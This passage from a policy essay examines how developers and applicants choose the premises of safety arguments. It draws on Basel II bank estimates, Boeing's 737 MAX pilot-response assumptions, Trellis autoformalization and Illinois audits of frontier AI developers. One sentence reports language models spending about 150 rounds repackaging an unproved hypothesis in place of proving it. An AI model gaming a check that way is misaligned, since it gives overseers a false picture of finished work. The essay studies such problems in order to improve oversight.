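The study can't show what the bankers intended, but the banks don't seem to have simply lowered their old figures, because a bank's estimate for a borrower did not change significantly when an existing loan moved to the new rules. The problem was worst for new loans. In 2010, the estimates for loans made in the year after the reform were too low by about one percentage point more than those for loans made in the year before it. This could happen if a bank lends more to the kinds of firm for which its approved model's estimates are too low. The bank would then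 be selecting cases in which the model is wrong, without changing the model the supervisor approved.

### Pilot response in the 737 MAX assessment

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor had set off MCAS, a system that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looked at how Boeing had assessed this hazard. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, from September 2019, lists four of the assumptions Boeing used:

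1. Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
2. Doing so takes no exceptional skill or strength.
3. The pilot acts immediately to reduce the extra force on the controls.
4. Trained crews follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

Boeing used this expected response to classify unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determined which safety requirements the rest of the design had to meet.

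Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a flight simulator. It moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column become heavier and noticed the nose drop. But it did not simulate a cause for the movement. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, as well as the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall.

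The crews responded in different ways. On the Lion Air aircraft's second-to-last flight, the pilots worked through three checklists, switched off the electric control of the stabilizer and landed safely. A different crew met the same fault on its last flight. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered it each time, though only partly for the last few. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently switched off the electric control too, but the nose was still trimmed downwards and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash, the electric control seems to have been on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

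The NTSB found that none of the three crews behaved as Boeing had assumed. It made seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Under these, Boeing should reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and other manufacturers should do the same for their aircraft. The FAA should also notify foreign regulators, develop ways to validate assumptions about pilots and write these into its rules. The other two recommendations concern systems that would show pilots which action to take first.

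The assumptions Boeing applied to MCAS were the ones it used for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. In one circular, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that the pilot would act immediately. The case is therefore good evidence that a regulator can supply a bad premise, and only weak evidence that an applicant picks favourable ones. But Boeing itself chose to test the assumptions without the other alarms.

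### What carries over to proofs

The banks put statistical estimates into a capital formula, and Boeing used judgement and simulator tests to classify a hazard. Neither supplied a formal proof, but a proof checker would not have helped in either case. It could have confirmed that the banks had applied the formula correctly, but the result would still have been too low because the estimated probabilities were too low.

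The robot vendor's error may not be the same size as the banks'. A bank saves capital with every small reduction in an estimate, but the vendor gains nothing by lowering the assumed walking speed further once its proof works. Researchers could also measure the banks' error because they knew which of thousands of borrowers had defaulted. A safety proof about rare accidents may be wrong for years before anyone can tell.

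An assessor can also copy the German study by asking someone with no stake in the result to estimate the same quantity as the vendor, without seeing the vendor's figure. If independent testers keep finding longer braking distances than the vendor does, the assessor has some reason to doubt the vendor's other figures too.

### Fixing the premises before proof work starts

An assessor can also change who writes the premises or when. Six arrangements are open to them:

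| Arrangement | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the premises before proof work starts | A new review whenever one has to change | The vendor can search in private first |
| Have an independent body write the threat model | Experts' time and slow updates | The body may be wrong or captured |
| Pay an opponent to attack only the premises | Fees and access to the system | Whoever hires the opponent may prefer a gentle one |
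| Require proofs under several models | More modelling and more proofs | The models may share a mistake |
| Keep a register of attempted proofs | Record-keeping and checks | Private attempts are easy to hide |
| Make the vendor liable if a premise fails | Insurance and lawsuits | The vendor may be unable to pay |

Mathematicians have already tried settling the statement before proving it. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (Pegden, 2026) describes Trellis, a system in which language models translate published proofs into Lean. In early experiments with simpler systems, one inaccurate definition often changed the meaning of every theorem a project was meant to prove. In another experiment, nearly every lemma depended on an unproved hypothesis, and the models spent about 150 rounds renaming and repackaging it.

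Trellis therefore settles the theorem statements before the models write any Lean proofs. A program identifies the definitions that affect the meaning of the main theorems, and a person must approve both those definitions and the theorems. The person must also review any changes to them that a model later proposes. This is close to Kang and Kim's requirement that people fix the formal system before choosing the statement to prove.

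The human part of the work is small. For the main theorem of a recent paper on Ramsey numbers, which concern patterns that every large enough network must contain, the person had to approve the statement and two definitions. The models took about two days to translate that paper's five main theorems into 12,854 lines of Lean.

This is easier in mathematics than in safety, because the published paper already states what the theorem should be, and a safety proof has no such original. Banning all changes would be a mistake, since the vendor may discover during the proof that it needs another premise, such as where on the robot to measure the sensor's range from. With a Trellis-style review, the assessor at least sees the order of events. If the vendor asks to lower the walking speed the day after the proof failed, the assessor can consider that timing when judging the vendor's reasons.

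But a vendor can run a proof checker on its own computers, find premises that make the proof succeed, and only then submit them for approval. Fixing the premises early works only if the vendor hasn't started on the proof, or if someone else chooses the premises.

### Giving the choice to someone else

Suppose a standards body decides that hospital robots must allow for people approaching at 2.5 m/s. The original robot and a person could then close the gap by 2.2 m, more than the 2 m at which the robot detects people, so the proof fails. The vendor can't lower the assumed walking speed, so it has to change the robot, for example by reducing its top speed from 2 to 1.8 m/s so that the gap closes by at most 1.96 m. The main advantage of having someone else write the threat model is that the vendor has to respond to a failed proof by making the robot safer and can't just choose a more convenient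 premise.

But the body has to keep its threat model up to date. The FAA's guidance on safety assessments dated from 1988, and a joint study by the FAA and industry had already concluded in 2002 that the methods for predicting how people respond to failures needed improvement. As with a shared world model, a mistake in the threat model affects every product that relies on it.

A paid opponent can look for such mistakes. In Boeing's case, an opponent who challenged only the assumptions could have asked what else happens in the cockpit when a sensor fails, and repeated the simulator test with the alarms on. Checking the assumptions is a smaller job than checking the whole aircraft, and it needs no expertise in proofs.

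If the assessor lets any false premise earn the fee, the opponent can collect it by filming one visitor walking at 1.6 m/s, although the robot's proof still works up to 2.17 m/s. It is better to pay for a realistic case that takes a premise past its threshold value, or for several smaller errors that together defeat the proof. The assessor should also choose the opponent, even if the vendor pays.

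Requiring proofs of the same conclusion under several models helps because the conclusion is then true as long as at least one of the models covers reality. But extra proofs add little if all the models share a doubtful premise, such as that the floor is dry.

The models also have to be about the same claim. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) points out that the simulations, run-time monitors and safety cases for one system may each treat uncertainty or acceptable risk differently. For example, two proofs that a robot is "safe" add little to each other if one allows light contact and the other doesn't.

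A register of attempted proofs would show the assessor how many premise sets the vendor tried, which they need to know to correct for the vendor's search. Language models may make thousands of attempts at a single theorem, so registering each new set of premises is more practical than registering each attempt. Enforcement is hard because a vendor can test premises in secret with only a computer, whereas a secret drug trial still needs patients and doctors. The register would depend on penalties for omitting sets and on employees who report omissions.

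Liability gives the vendor a reason to choose better premises even when no one is watching it. But the payment has to be large if most failures go unpunished. If a convenient premise brings the vendor a million euros in profit and there is a 5% chance that an accident will be traced to that premise, the payment must exceed 20 million euros for the vendor to lose money on average. A small company might go bankrupt before paying that much, and no company could pay for the worst accidents that people fear from AI.

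The contract can instead make the vendor pay whenever measurements show that a premise has failed, even if nobody is hurt. For example, the vendor might owe the hospital a small sum each time someone approaches the robot faster than the proof assumed. Such payments would be frequent and easy to afford, and they would give the vendor a reason to assume a higher speed. The payments don't work when nobody would notice that a premise had failed, for example because a sensor missed someone.

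### Does the developer know best?

One objection to letting an outsider set the premises is that the developer knows its system better. An outsider's premises may be too crude, or may leave out a hazard that only the engineers have noticed. Regulators introduced Basel II partly because their own broad categories distorted lending by treating safe and risky loans alike.

The German banks did have better information. The interest rates they charged seem to have predicted defaults better than the probabilities they reported to the regulator, but they had little reason to put that information into the figures that determined how much capital they had to hold. When a developer claims superior knowledge, the assessor can ask which figures it uses when its own money is at stake. If the robot vendor tells its insurer to expect braking at 3 m/s² and tells the assessor to expect 4, the assessor should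 use 3.

Outsiders can have interests too. A standards body often depends on engineers from the companies it regulates, because few other people have the expertise. Large companies may also favour complicated rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In Germany, the large banks that could afford the model-based approach gained at the expense of smaller ones. A favourable threat model may do more harm when it comes from an outside body than from a vendor, because the outside body's name makes people less suspicious.

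Neither side has to choose all the premises. In one version of Basel II, banks estimated only the probability of default, and the regulator set standard values for the other quantities, such as the share of a loan lost in a default. In the more advanced version, banks estimated those as well. Behn and colleagues found the same problems in both versions, but they were much more pronounced in the advanced one. This suggests that having the regulator set some of the premises helps, although the banks that used each version may have differed in other ways.

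A sensible division for a safety proof is for the developer to supply the figures for its own machine, which the assessor can measure, and an outsider the premises about people and surroundings. The developer should be free to add hazards the outsider missed, but to remove one it should have to show that the hazard can't occur. This uses the developer's knowledge while giving it less freedom to choose premises that suit it.

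### Safety arguments from AI developers

Developers of the most advanced AI systems write most of their own safety arguments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before its release. OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls them an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Safety cases are arguments from evidence, not formal proofs, but whoever writes them still has to choose assumptions and definitions.

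Even the definition of a catastrophe can vary within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers the company's duties under Californian and European law, and notes that OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. This can be reasonable, because the law changes more slowly than the science. But a reader told that a risk is below OpenAI's threshold has to find out which definition the claim uses.

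The people who write an in-house safety case also depend on the company for their jobs. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (October 2026), Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI had dismissed them the week before and that they worried their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. This is the dismissed employees' own account. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, a company's employees can't be its independent assessors.

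OpenAI has since invited outside organisations to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first, and describes protocols for scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. For judging premises, the most important question is whether the outsiders can decide which assumptions to test.

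### What an Illinois auditor may examine

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require developers of the largest models, if their annual revenue is above 500 million dollars, to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. From 2028, they will also have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

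The legislature has defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A developer can't weaken this definition to pass the audit. However, the developer sets its own thresholds for when a model is capable enough to pose such a risk, and it chooses how to assess them.

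The auditor checks compliance with the Act's framework requirements, a role also described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer has to give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for this, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict copying and note-taking.

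The Illinois Act does not mention assumptions, so an auditor has no explicit duty to judge whether they are true, though the auditor can see any that appear in material needed for the audit. Suppose a developer's framework assumes that no user can combine several harmless-looking answers into instructions for a weapon. If the developer follows the framework, the auditor could report substantial compliance even if the assumption is false.

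Two provisions might allow an auditor to go further. The section the audit covers also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could question an assumption that the developer has published as a fact. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which protects most honest mistakes. Elsewhere, the Act lets developers comply with a federal law instead if that law requires, among other things, an independent audit of their "assessment of catastrophic risks". This suggests that the legislature expected audits to cover the risk assessments themselves, not just whether the developer had carried them out. No court has yet decided how far an auditor may go.

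A compliance audit can still catch a developer that doesn't do what it promised. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and did not do so. An auditor could check this by looking for the documents. Judging an assumption about how attackers behave takes much more expertise. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the field has only until 2028 to build the auditing skills the law requires.

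The Act is also weaker than Trellis on timing. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval first. The published versions will at least form a partial register of changes, so an auditor can check whether the developer relaxed a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have exceeded the old one.

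The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first violation costs at most a million dollars, or 0.2% of the revenue at which the law begins to apply, and later ones at most three million each. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act, but people keep their rights under other laws.

An auditor could already do more than the law requires. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the information they reviewed, and the auditor could add a list of the assumptions behind each risk assessment, with the evidence for each assumption and the date the assumption last changed. The state agency that administers the Act must report by January 2029 and may recommend amendments, so it could propose making this list compulsory.
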